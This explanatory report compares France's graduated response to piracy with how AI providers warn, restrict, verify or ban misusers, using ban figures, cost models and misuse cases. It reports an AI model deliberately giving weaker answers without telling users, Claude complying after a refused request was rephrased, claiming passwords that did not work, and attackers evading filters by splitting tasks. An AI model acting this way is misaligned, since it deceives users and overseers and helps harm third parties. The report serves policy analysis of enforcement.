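| Do old violations lapse? | Yes, if the time limit passes | None known | None known | Stricter filters end after a cleaner period; no rule known for warnings | None known |
| Who decides? | Arcom on referral, then a prosecutor or court | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |

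France's time limit restricts the authority, which has to start over once the time has passed, while OpenAI's deadline restricts the user, who may lose the account by missing it. A provider with no expiry rule could hold a two-year-old warning against someone. That helps it catch people who wait between attempts at misuse, but it is hard on a crime writer whose work trips a filter once a year.

A provider can also delete the evidence for a warning while the warning still counts. Google keeps prompts, their context and the model's replies for 55 days to detect abuse. If it still counts a first violation after that, its staff may no longer have the conversation they would need to check whether the flag was correct.

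### What the 11.4 million bans include

Anthropic's reported account bans rose from 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) to 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026), then to 11.4 million in the next six months, or about 63,000 a day. At that rate, two days of Anthropic's bans equal the number of first notices Arcom sent in all of 2024.

The more than sixteenfold rise in bans in a year doesn't mean that misuse rose as much. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaching its terms of service or for being created in a country where it does not offer Claude, so someone in an unsupported country who only wants a recipe may count the same as someone writing malware. The total counts accounts rather than people, so a spammer who opens 500 accounts with a script can add 500 bans. Some bans are mistakes, which Anthropic may reverse on appeal.

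The first total may not be comparable with the later ones. In August 2025, Anthropic listed only violations of its Usage Policy as grounds for action. By January 2026, it had added breaches of its consumer and commercial terms and of its policy on supported regions. It gave this longer list for both the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so the added grounds cannot explain the nearly eightfold rise between those two periods. More users, better detection or a campaign against fake accounts might explain it. Anthropic does not break down the total by reason, so readers can't tell which of these contributed.

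In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of child sexual exploitation to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports. Even if every report concerned a different banned account, these would make up only about one ban in 750. The other bans may include many serious cases too, but the total doesn't show how many.

### How many warned users stop?

The number of bans doesn't show how often warned users avoid a ban, because we don't know how many people Anthropic warned. Suppose that 10 million of the 11.4 million banned accounts had received a warning first. Then 80% of warned accounts avoided a ban if Anthropic warned 50 million, but only 17% did if it warned 12 million. Both are compatible with the published total, and so is the possibility that most bans came without any warning.

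Anthropic's separate EU report covers only certain features of Claude.ai from May to December 2025. As in France, a count of warnings in that report would not be enough on its own, because readers would also need to know what the warned accounts did afterwards.

A provider could reveal more about the effect of its warnings than HADOPI did, because it can see what happens on an account after a warning. Some users will keep using the account without breaking the rules again, which suggests that they understood the warning and complied. Others will stop using the account. They may have given up, or they may have opened a new account or gone to another company, and in France either outcome would have counted as a success. A provider could publish figures for these groups separately, along with the number of users flagged again within, say, 30 days.

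## Can AI access be reduced in stages?

A French court could only suspend a home connection or leave it on, but a provider can reduce access to a hosted model in several ways. It can limit how much someone uses the model, which subjects or abilities are available, which tools the model may operate and whom a customer may serve with it. It can also require users to prove who they are. These measures can fill the gap between a warning and a ban, but each works against some harms and hardly affects others.

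### Fewer messages

A rate limit caps how much an account may use a model in a given time. The provider's server counts requests from each user, organisation or API key. Once the count reaches the cap, the server returns an error instead of passing the request to the model. OpenAI, for example, caps requests and tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) per minute and per day, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). Because providers already use such caps to ration computing power, they can lower the cap for someone who misuses the model without building anything new.

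Suppose a spammer uses one prompt to write each personalised e-mail. If the provider cuts the account's limit from 10,000 to 100 prompts a day, the spammer can write 99% fewer e-mails. If one e-mail in 1,000 produces a victim, the number of victims falls from ten a day to one every ten days. The provider would also have to cap tokens, because a spammer who asks for 100 e-mails per prompt could still get 10,000 a day.

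The same cut does little against someone who needs one useful answer, such as a missing step in making a toxin. If the model answers the first prompt, the user doesn't need the other 99 prompts. A cap matters more if a filter blocks most attempts. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt gets through in a day, assuming each attempt is equally likely to succeed, independently of the others.

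| Chance that a single attempt gets through | 10,000 attempts a day | 100 attempts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Almost 100% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 1% |

The cap delays a persistent user by a day or two with the weakest filter. With the strongest, the average wait rises from one day to 100 days, which gives the provider time to notice the blocked attempts and close the account.

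Rate limits also slow down users that a warning cannot influence, such as an AI agent that remembers nothing from earlier sessions. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes rules for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain, with sanctions that rise from warnings to rate limits, then loss of privileges, and finally bans.

### A weaker model for one subject

Anthropic restricts some subjects on its Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models for all users. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, automated classifiers check every request. If they flag one as offensive hacking or virology, for example, the app normally sends it to a less capable Opus model, tells the user and labels the answer. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back. The classifiers also check files and search results, so a web page can trigger the switch even if the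 user typed nothing suspicious.

For some subjects, including biology, Anthropic charges for requests that it blocks before the model has answered. It says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its filters. An innocent user whose request is blocked by mistake in effect pays a small fine.

Switching a user to a weaker model can limit a harm that needs only one answer, but only if the weaker model cannot give that answer. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Sending those requests to an older model would therefore have done little to hinder an attacker. Switching would also do little against spam, because a weaker model can write a convincing e-mail.

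### No tools, or no customers

A language model only produces output such as text, so when an AI agent runs code or opens a web page, other software, called a tool, carries out the model's instruction and returns the result. A provider that operates the tools can switch them off for one account. Suppose an attacker's agent probes 1,000 servers overnight. Without tools, the attacker would have to run each probe and paste the result into the chat, which would take about 33 hours at two minutes per server. Losing tools would hinder an amateur more than a programmer, who could ask the model to write a script and run it elsewhere. API customers also run many tools on their own computers, where the provider cannot switch them off.

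A provider can also let a firm use a model internally but bar it from offering the model to customers. The provider ties the permission to one project or workspace, so the firm's public product, which uses a different key, can't use the model. This limits harm by people the provider has never checked.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives security professionals looser filters, requires separate approval for work done for clients. A security firm may get approval if its own staff use Claude and clients receive only the finished work. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers prompt Claude themselves.

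### Proof of identity

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that users may have to show a physical government photo ID and take a live selfie to use certain capabilities, or as part of safety checks. An identity check doesn't block any prompts, but it may deter people who fear that the provider could trace them, and it makes it harder for banned users to return under another name. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends such checks partly for the second reason. They are less useful against someone who has already obtained a dangerous answer, or who passes the check honestly and then misuses the model.

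### Who proposed staged access?

Before today's chatbots, Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, described a way to release AI in which developers keep a system on their own computers and let people use it remotely. Users could benefit from its safe capabilities but could not copy or modify it. Most later proposals for reducing access depend on this arrangement, because a provider cannot withdraw a model that someone has already downloaded.

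*Deployment Corrections*, by O'Brien, Ee and Williams, lists responses that an AI provider can use after releasing a model. The provider can restrict particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove capabilities, prohibit certain uses or shut the model down. It might shorten the context window, the amount of text the model can consider at once, or stop customers from training the model further. The paper presents these measures as a set of tools for responding to incidents and does not arrange them as a sequence of penalties.

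Several proposals borrow from "know your customer" rules, which require banks to form a reasonable belief about who their customers are. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests similar vetting for people who want access to a model with dual-use capabilities, which can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would instead apply the checks to customers who rent enough computing power to train a powerful model.

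Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, offers the most detailed scheme for individual users. An attacker can split a dangerous question into several innocent-looking ones, such as which features on the surface of a virus are recognised by human antibodies. A filter that checks only the text cannot distinguish the attacker from a vaccine researcher. Wybitul would sort answers by risk and require a suitable credential for each category. Basic biology would stay open, gene-editing protocols might need an ID check costing less than $2, and details of viral surface proteins might need a biosafety certificate. Repeat violators could face increasing restrictions. Wybitul presents this as a high-level proposal, and nobody has tested whether classifiers can sort answers reliably enough for it to work.

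The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists staged access as a possible safety measure for the most advanced models. A provider might first open its API only to vetted users, then admit more as it learns how people use the model. This makes the release more cautious, but the code does not set out penalties for users who break the rules. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The paper assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" for significant actions. Such wording makes it hard for outsiders to predict when a company would restrict access.

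*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes three permanent tiers. Anyone could use deliberately limited models anonymously, registered users could use more capable ones, and only vetted organisations could use the most powerful. The tiers are designed to give trusted users more access, but a provider can also move a misuser down a tier as a milder sanction than a ban.

### Verified access for security work

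OpenAI and Anthropic already run tiered access programmes for cybersecurity, where the same request may come from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now part of OpenAI's Daybreak product suite. The table shows the tiers at both companies. Penetration testing means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission.

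| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Adults applying individually, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals on some models for defensive work such as malware analysis |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and access to specialised cyber models |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis and checks on vulnerabilities |
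| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and development of attack tools |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, after a review with the US government |

Some safeguards remain after approval. In all three tiers, Anthropic still prohibits extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic. OpenAI leaves the looser settings off by default and requires separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, one of its specialised models.

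Users can lose this access without misusing anything. Individual Daybreak members must keep an eligible paid plan, strong account security and a physical security key, which makes a verified account harder to steal. OpenAI can withdraw approval from members who no longer meet these conditions, but they keep their ordinary ChatGPT accounts and chats. Members who lost access over account security must fix the problem, pass the identity check again and reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

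OpenAI also once removed individual Blue members because of a fault in its own verification process. It apologised, but told them to reapply under the current rules, again without guaranteeing they would regain access.

Anthropic says it may "review, narrow, or withdraw" access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Narrowing access would be a partial sanction. But if an API customer exceeds the user limit for Red Team or Specialized Access, all of its workspaces lose access to the programme, including for colleagues who did nothing wrong, until the customer is back within the limit.

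Moving an innocent user down a tier can cost them less than suspending them. In the earlier cost model with fairly reliable flags, a wrongful suspension costs an innocent user €100, and a provider should warn first if a misuser who carries on would do less than €74 of harm. If a demotion costs the innocent user only €10 and stops just as much harm, the limit falls to €7.40, so the provider can justify acting sooner. But a penetration tester who loses the tools needed for a contract may lose far more than €10, and a demoted misuser can still do whatever the ordinary tier allows.

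### One user or everybody?

A provider that can't tell which users to restrict may have to restrict everybody. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered to selected partners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Most Fable users got access back on 1 July, after the government lifted the order. By then, OpenAI had also limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Both restrictions arose from the government's security concerns and did not depend on what users had done.

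A general restriction can also make sense when one mistake could be catastrophic and the provider cannot yet tell harmless requests from harmful ones. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August, it retrained the classifier to block fewer harmless questions, such as those about lab results. This reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Professional work in virology and drug development still triggered the switch. Anthropic has since introduced a verification programme that gives life scientists looser biology filters.

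A general restriction can burden some users heavily even if it affects a small share of queries. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries to a model, but those could include nearly every question a virologist asks at work.

Keeping some trusted users connected during a general cut-off can reduce the damage. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recommends that AI companies preserve access for allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders even if others lose it. But in a scenario in *Deployment Corrections*, a company decides against such an exception because attackers could hack the trusted accounts and keep using the model.

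### Restrictions that users cannot see

A provider could also weaken a model's answers without telling the user. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its system card, a document about the model's safety, disclosed that the model would give deliberately less effective answers if it detected certain requests about building advanced AI, without notifying the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

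AI researchers objected within hours. One of them, Nathan Lambert, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models for his work in an underhand way. Anthropic soon apologised and made the restriction visible. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought dropping the restriction would be much better.

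Hiding a restriction can avoid tipping off attackers, as a visible block or a warning would, but determined attackers can put the same question to another model and compare the answers. An honest engineer has no reason to suspect a problem and may spend a week testing bad advice. If notified, the engineer could reword the question, use another tool or report a false positive. A hidden restriction also gives users who don't know about it no reason to change their behaviour.

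### Whom identity checks exclude

Identity checks shut out some people who have done nothing wrong. Daybreak is not available in every region. If someone fails the identity check, OpenAI's support staff cannot override the result or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic does not accept digital IDs or temporary paper documents, so a person waiting for a replacement passport may have no acceptable ID.

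Other requirements favour established organisations. Anthropic does not let individuals apply for Red Team Access. A small testing firm without recognised industry credentials must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates. Each condition makes it harder for an attacker to set up a fake company but also excludes capable new firms.

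Universities can create a similar barrier. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined ten programmes that give academics access to advanced AI. In eight or nine, the public terms did not clearly show how a researcher could use an award without an institution's involvement. Some of those terms were merely unclear, so the programmes may not all exclude independent researchers. Klyman (2024) warned that strict enforcement of use policies can keep researchers out.

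The checks also create sensitive records. When Anthropic introduced the checks in April 2026, some users worried that the company might store their data and use it for other purposes, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. Anthropic says a contractor, Persona, holds the ID images and selfies. It also says that Anthropic staff can view them when necessary, such as for an appeal, and that it does not train models on them.

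Even if the images stay safe, an identity check can link a person's real name to their questions to a model. European judges worried about what a list of shared films could reveal about a French household. A record of someone's questions about illness, politics or a failing marriage could reveal much more. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme requires data retention by default so that the company can look for misuse, which makes it harder for verified users to keep such a record short.

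## How do harms from an AI model differ from copying a film?

A household that shares a film costs rights holders a little money, so France risked little by waiting months to see whether it did so again. Most misuse of an AI model probably does no more harm than that. But in the worst cases, someone misusing a model can deceive thousands of people or break into a government's computers within days, and might one day use it to help start an epidemic. If the provider only sends a warning at first in such cases, the harm may be done before it takes a second step.

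### What one user can do

Arcom estimates that piracy caused €1.5 billion in losses in 2023, about €1.2 billion of it for films, series and other audiovisual works and €290 million for sport. It counted 11.7 million people in France using illegal sources in 2021 and 7.6 million in 2025, so the average user cost rights holders between €128 and €197 a year.

Downloading a single film does little harm. On a peer-to-peer network, every piece one person receives was sent by another, so the average user uploads about as much as they download. Someone who downloads one film therefore gives strangers the equivalent of about one more copy. Even if each copy replaced a €10 sale, the loss would be €20.

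The harm from AI misuse varies widely. Insults and requests for forbidden jokes may harm nobody, especially if the model refuses to answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a much more harmful case, in which an app studio in China used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these AI personas chatted with at least 25,000 people, who had to buy coins to keep writing once they had used up their quota. The studio told its customers that everyone on the apps was human, and it recruited some real people to take the video calls that Claude could not. Anthropic does not estimate how much the customers spent.

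The most serious possible harm is a pandemic. In May 2026, Anthropic found a researcher using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Related viruses have killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections, but they do not yet spread efficiently from person to person. Anthropic does not claim that the researcher meant harm. The knowledge could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help someone create a dangerous strain or lead to a laboratory accident.

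### Hours instead of months

Under the French procedure, the regulator had two months to send a first notice, then six months to catch the household again, then another year to catch it a third time. A household that kept infringing at the average rate for those six months would have cost rights holders less than €100.

An attack using an AI agent can be over before a French subscriber would have received HADOPI's first warning e-mail. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude to try to break into the computers of about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group, which Anthropic identified as sponsored by the Chinese state, succeeded in a handful of cases. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

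Anthropic gives timings for two parts of such an operation. Finding a weakness and using it to get in took one to four hours of Claude's time and two to ten minutes of a person's. Copying a database and sorting the contents by their value to a spy took another two to six hours of Claude's time and five to twenty minutes of a person's. Even at the upper end of these ranges, the two parts together took ten hours of Claude's time and half an hour of a person's.

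Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and banned accounts as it identified them over the next ten days. That is very fast by French standards but slow compared with the attack. Anthropic does not say how long the group had been active before then, only that the attackers posed as security testers and avoided detection long enough to launch the campaign. Switching off an account takes seconds, so most of the delay must have come from noticing the attack and working out which accounts were involved.

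Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. This slowed them down, but later attackers also worked quickly. Anthropic reports that in one of the 2026 cases, criminals went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using ready-made software that lets AI agents search for and exploit weaknesses quickly, cheaply and without tiring. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October.

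The NCSC did not think AI had given these attackers new abilities. They exploited old weaknesses, and ordinary good security would have stopped nearly everything the agency had seen. The tools were also noisy, which made them easy for defenders to spot. Martin gives no figure for the rise. Many of the attackers used open models or bought access from illegal resellers, so no provider could have warned them. The report is better evidence of how fast an attack can now move than of how much misuse a provider could prevent.

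Official deadlines for reporting incidents are longer than these attacks last. Under the EU's code of practice, companies have between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. The companies can act faster. OpenAI told the institute that it can quickly restrict a model's tools or capabilities, and the Chinese developer Z.ai told it that it can return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours.

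### What a later penalty can repair

Piracy losses are financial, so money can make up for them, at least in principle. A court can order an infringer to pay damages, and a studio that receives them is roughly where it would have been without the piracy. If the authority acts a year late, the losses are larger, but money can still cover them. No payment can compensate a person who dies because someone misused an AI model.

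Stolen information falls somewhere in between. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Even if the authority changes its passwords, the thieves will still have those people's information.

A ban also cannot take back the help that a model has already given. A consultant, probably working with Mali's intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance system that covers roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which stopped further design work, but the system was already running on local computers with other models and stayed in place. In another case, weapons engineers in Yemen had already built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

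A French household kept its films after a warning, but they did little further damage once it stopped sharing them. A surveillance system built with an AI model may do most of its harm after the user is banned. The usual argument for starting gently, that the enforcer can be harsher next time, fails if the first successful misuse is what matters.

### Who bears the risk of a second chance?

When the French system gave file sharers a second chance, the loss fell on rights holders, who had campaigned for graduated response and supplied the reports. That loss is also spread across many of them. Arcom estimates that professional sports clubs lose €130 million a year to piracy, and that amateur sport loses €15 million because it receives a share of a tax on broadcasting rights. Any one household causes only a tiny part of these losses.

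When an AI provider gives a fraudster a second chance, the risk falls on particular people who know nothing about it. A dating app user who believes they are writing to a human cannot report a violation. In a case of police surveillance in China, Anthropic reports that Claude first refused a request and then, after the user rephrased it, produced guidance naming ten private citizens to target for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring of their movements. If Anthropic had sent a warning and waited for a second attempt, those ten people would have faced that risk in the meantime.

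A person who swears at a chatbot, or asks it for explicit fiction that nobody else will read, may break a rule without putting anyone at risk. Warning that person instead of cutting off access doesn't harm a third party, so the provider can be more patient than the French authority was.

### What the provider can see

File sharers acted in public, so rights holders could gather evidence by recording the offence itself, without help from the internet provider.

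Usually only the provider can read a user's prompts, and even the provider may be unable to, because some business customers have an arrangement under which it does not retain their data. Anthropic says that one platform serving scientists in countries where Claude is not available used such an arrangement to hide their prompts.

The provider may also read every message and still miss the misuse. The espionage group split its attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own. On the dating apps, Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion chatbot, and nothing in an individual chat revealed how the studio made money or that it had promised customers real people. A buyer for Russian defence customers asked a chatbot to write price quotes and tender documents, which are routine business paperwork.

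OpenAI has described the same difficulty with conversations about harming people. A user may show a faint sign of intent in one conversation and later make a related request that looks harmless on its own. The company has developed short "safety summaries" to carry such context into later conversations.

A provider may not flag an operation until weeks after it starts. In France, the authority sent a first notice after the first infringement it acted on, and it was reasonable to guess that this was the user's first offence. That guess would be wrong for a fraudster who gets a first warning after two weeks and two million messages.

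Private prompts also let the provider act before any harm occurs, whereas French agents recorded an infringement only while somebody was committing it. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus spread more easily. Anthropic then investigated who had sent it, found a platform serving dozens of researchers, and banned the accounts linked to it. Because the filter had blocked every exchange connected with the request, the company could take time to investigate without giving further help on that application. This approach worked better than a warning or an immediate suspension would have.

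### The threshold at three levels

In the earlier cost model, a warning is better than immediate suspension if *H*, the harm a misuser who ignores the warning does before being detected again, is below a threshold. The threshold rises with *E*, the harm done by suspending an innocent user.

File sharing passes this test easily. With fairly reliable flags and Arcom's own claim that 75% of subscribers stop, the threshold was 0.74*E*. Since *H* is less than €100 even over six months, warning first is better if a wrongful suspension costs a household more than about €130, which a month without internet probably does.

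The table applies the model to three kinds of AI misuse. All the values are assumptions, chosen to show how the answer changes.

| Flagged use | Correct flags (*q*) | Misusers who stop after a warning (*d*) | Suspended misusers who return (*e*) | *E* | Warn first if *H* is below | Assumed *H* | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude or borderline request | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.1 | €100 | €670 | €1 | Warn |
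| Fraud campaign | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | €1,000 | €280 | €18,000 | Suspend |
| Serious attempt at a biological weapon | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | €10,000 | €20,000 | €3 million | Suspend |

For a rude or borderline request, warning users does far less harm than suspending them. If the provider flags 100 users and warns them all, the misusers who carry on do about €12.50 of harm. If it suspends all 100, the 50 innocent users lose €5,000 in total. The provider should still warn even if it has underestimated the harm from misuse by a factor of several hundred.

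The fraud row in the table uses the scale of the dating apps and treats the whole operation as one customer. If each of the 25,000 people lost €10, the studio took €250,000 in two weeks, or about €18,000 a day. The table assumes that the provider catches the fraudster again after one day. A warning would be the better choice only if the provider did so within about 22 minutes.

But a wrongful suspension can cost much more than €1,000. If the flagged customer is a real dating company with thousands of paying users, cutting it off might cost more than €64,000, and above that figure a warning is again the better choice under the model. The best response to such a flag is probably to have someone look at the account within the hour. Google first e-mails developers to ask what the model is for, which would also help if the customer had to answer quickly.

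The biological row depends on a guess about a very unlikely event. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that a misuser who keeps access will, as a result, carry out an attack that kills 10,000 people. That is one expected death. If society counts a death as a loss of €3 million, *H* is €3 million, 150 times the threshold. No later step can undo such an attack, and a warning would do little to prevent it, because an e-mail is unlikely to stop someone determined to build a biological weapon, who may need only one more answer from the model.

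Suspension could still be cheaper even if nearly all the flags were wrong. If only one flag in 100 is correct, the threshold rises to about €2 million, still below the €3 million estimate for *H*. The provider would then suspend 99 innocent people for each real misuser, and many of them would be scientists working on vaccines or treatments. Nobody knows the true chance of an attack. If it is one in 100,000, *H* falls to €300,000 and a warning becomes cheaper.

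A narrower measure avoids much of this uncertainty. Suppose the provider blocks only dangerous biology questions while a person reviews the account, and this costs an innocent scientist €1,000 instead of €10,000. If the block works as well as a suspension, the threshold falls to about €200,000, and blocking at once is better even at the lower chance of an attack. Anthropic's filters similarly restricted the bird flu researcher, who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks but could do the work only on the company's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mainly clerical help from those models, with planning and data analysis.

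### Violations that already skip the warning

Providers already skip the warning for some of the most serious violations. OpenAI has a "zero-tolerance policy" for using its tools to help commit violence. In a report on its moderation in 2024, OpenAI gave uploading child sexual abuse material as an example of an egregious violation for which it closes an account. For other violations, its response depended on their severity and the user's record.

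The type of violation alone does not settle whether to warn a user or close the account. OpenAI's current help page lists child exploitation, facilitating violence and fraud as possible grounds for closing an account. But its reasons for a warning include sexual content involving minors, phishing and attempts to get around safety filters. Each label covers acts that differ greatly in seriousness, from uploading an image of real abuse to typing a request that the model refuses.

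Anthropic acts similarly in the serious cases it has published. Its accounts of the espionage campaign and the biological research describe investigations followed by bans, and do not mention warning the user. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 of the accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

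In two cases involving research on venoms and toxins, Anthropic banned the users for getting around its regional restrictions, so it did not have to decide whether a scientist meant to develop a painkiller or a poison. It could not have used that ground against someone doing identical work in a country where Claude is available. Anthropic concludes that filters alone cannot separate medical uses from harmful ones, and that such capabilities can be offered safely only to vetted users.

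A developer can skip the warning step and still show users a message. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to block searches for abuse material and show a message to people who attempt them, and refers developers to the charity Stop It Now for more information. Such a message can inform or deter users, but the block works even if they ignore it.

### Where copyright is still a fair guide

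These cases are far from typical. Anthropic describes the ones in its September 2026 report as the most notable and novel it had found. The company also searched 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions, where one might expect the most serious misuse, and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Accounts banned for malicious cyber activity also vary in how dangerous they are. Blockchain.News' *67% of Banned Accounts Used AI for Cyberattacks, Says Anthropic* reports that Anthropic rated 33% of them as medium or high risk in the first half of its study and 56% in the second half. Accounts that a provider flags but doesn't ban are presumably less dangerous.

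Some flags involve no violation. OpenAI's reviewers can dismiss a flag or give it low priority, and the company says that discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself lead to a permanent closure. Anthropic admits that its filters make mistakes in both directions. Between January and June 2026, it overturned 42,000 bans after 398,000 appeals, according to its transparency page. That is 11% of appeals but 0.4% of all bans. *q* was above 99% if all the users who did not appeal were rightly banned, and about 89% if Anthropic was wrong about them as often as about those who appealed. Bans should rest on better evidence than warnings, so the flags behind warnings are probably less reliable.

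Most flags are probably for minor or ambiguous violations. This is an inference, since no provider publishes a breakdown by severity, but a fairly safe one, because OpenAI describes a warning or a blocked reply as its typical response. Someone who pastes in an insulting message and asks for a sharper version, for example, is much more like a teenager sharing a comedy than like a spy. The French case is a reasonable comparison for these users because each violation does little harm, the enforcer may have the wrong person or may have misunderstood what they were doing, and waiting for a second violation risks little.

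The comparison with copyright is also useful for harms that are small individually but large in total. One shared film costs a studio little, and one fake product review misleads few people, but a million fake reviews can ruin a review site. A provider can warn someone who asks for ten fake reviews. If someone asks for 10,000, it should also lower their rate limit when it sends the warning, in case the warning does not work.

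Before treating a flag as minor, however, the provider needs to check the account's other activity. Each act of file sharing looked the same whether a household shared one film or a thousand, and counting reports was enough to tell light sharers from heavy ones. But the espionage group's requests could pass for routine security testing, and a system that judged them one by one might have sent the group only a reminder of the rules.

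## Does a ban keep a misuser out?

A ban does not reliably keep a misuser out, because the person can often open another account or go to a different company. OpenAI discovered one banned user's return only after that user had killed eight people.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. The conversations involved gun violence. Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but did not report it to the police because they had not found "credible and imminent planning", OpenAI's threshold for a referral. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, gave this account in a letter to Canada's AI minister.

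On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. After her name became public, OpenAI found that she had used a second ChatGPT account. Its existing system for detecting banned users who return had missed her. The company gave the second account to the police.

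Accounts differ on how OpenAI made its decision in June. According to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, the company said that staff had considered a referral and decided the conversations did not warrant one. In McIntyre's *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026), the people suing OpenAI claim that two reviewers saw a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. The provincial government alleges that the company's leaders rejected that advice. No court has tested either claim.

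Nobody knows whether a report would have prevented the attack, which came almost eight months after the ban. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the province argues in a court filing that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy". But the police had already dealt with the shooter several times, and the authorities had detained her more than once under mental health law. A report in June might have given them a reason to look again, or might have added little to what they knew.

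In the letter, O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. OpenAI had also loosened its referral criteria in the months before. A user no longer has to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack before the company can report them. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June.

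### Lawsuits and a Canadian bill

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in California. In September, staff and students were filing another 30 (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). By November, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits, including one from the province.

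The main legal question is whether a company that notices a possible danger must warn the police. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) notes that no court has applied such a duty to an AI company. One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that the constitutional right to free speech protects chatbot conversations.

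On 3 December, a federal judge ordered that the shooter's chat logs be released on 8 December, except for some passages. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the passages that will stay sealed for now include advice on making explosives or other weapons. The logs may show how much help she received after the ban, which would help in judging what the ban achieved.

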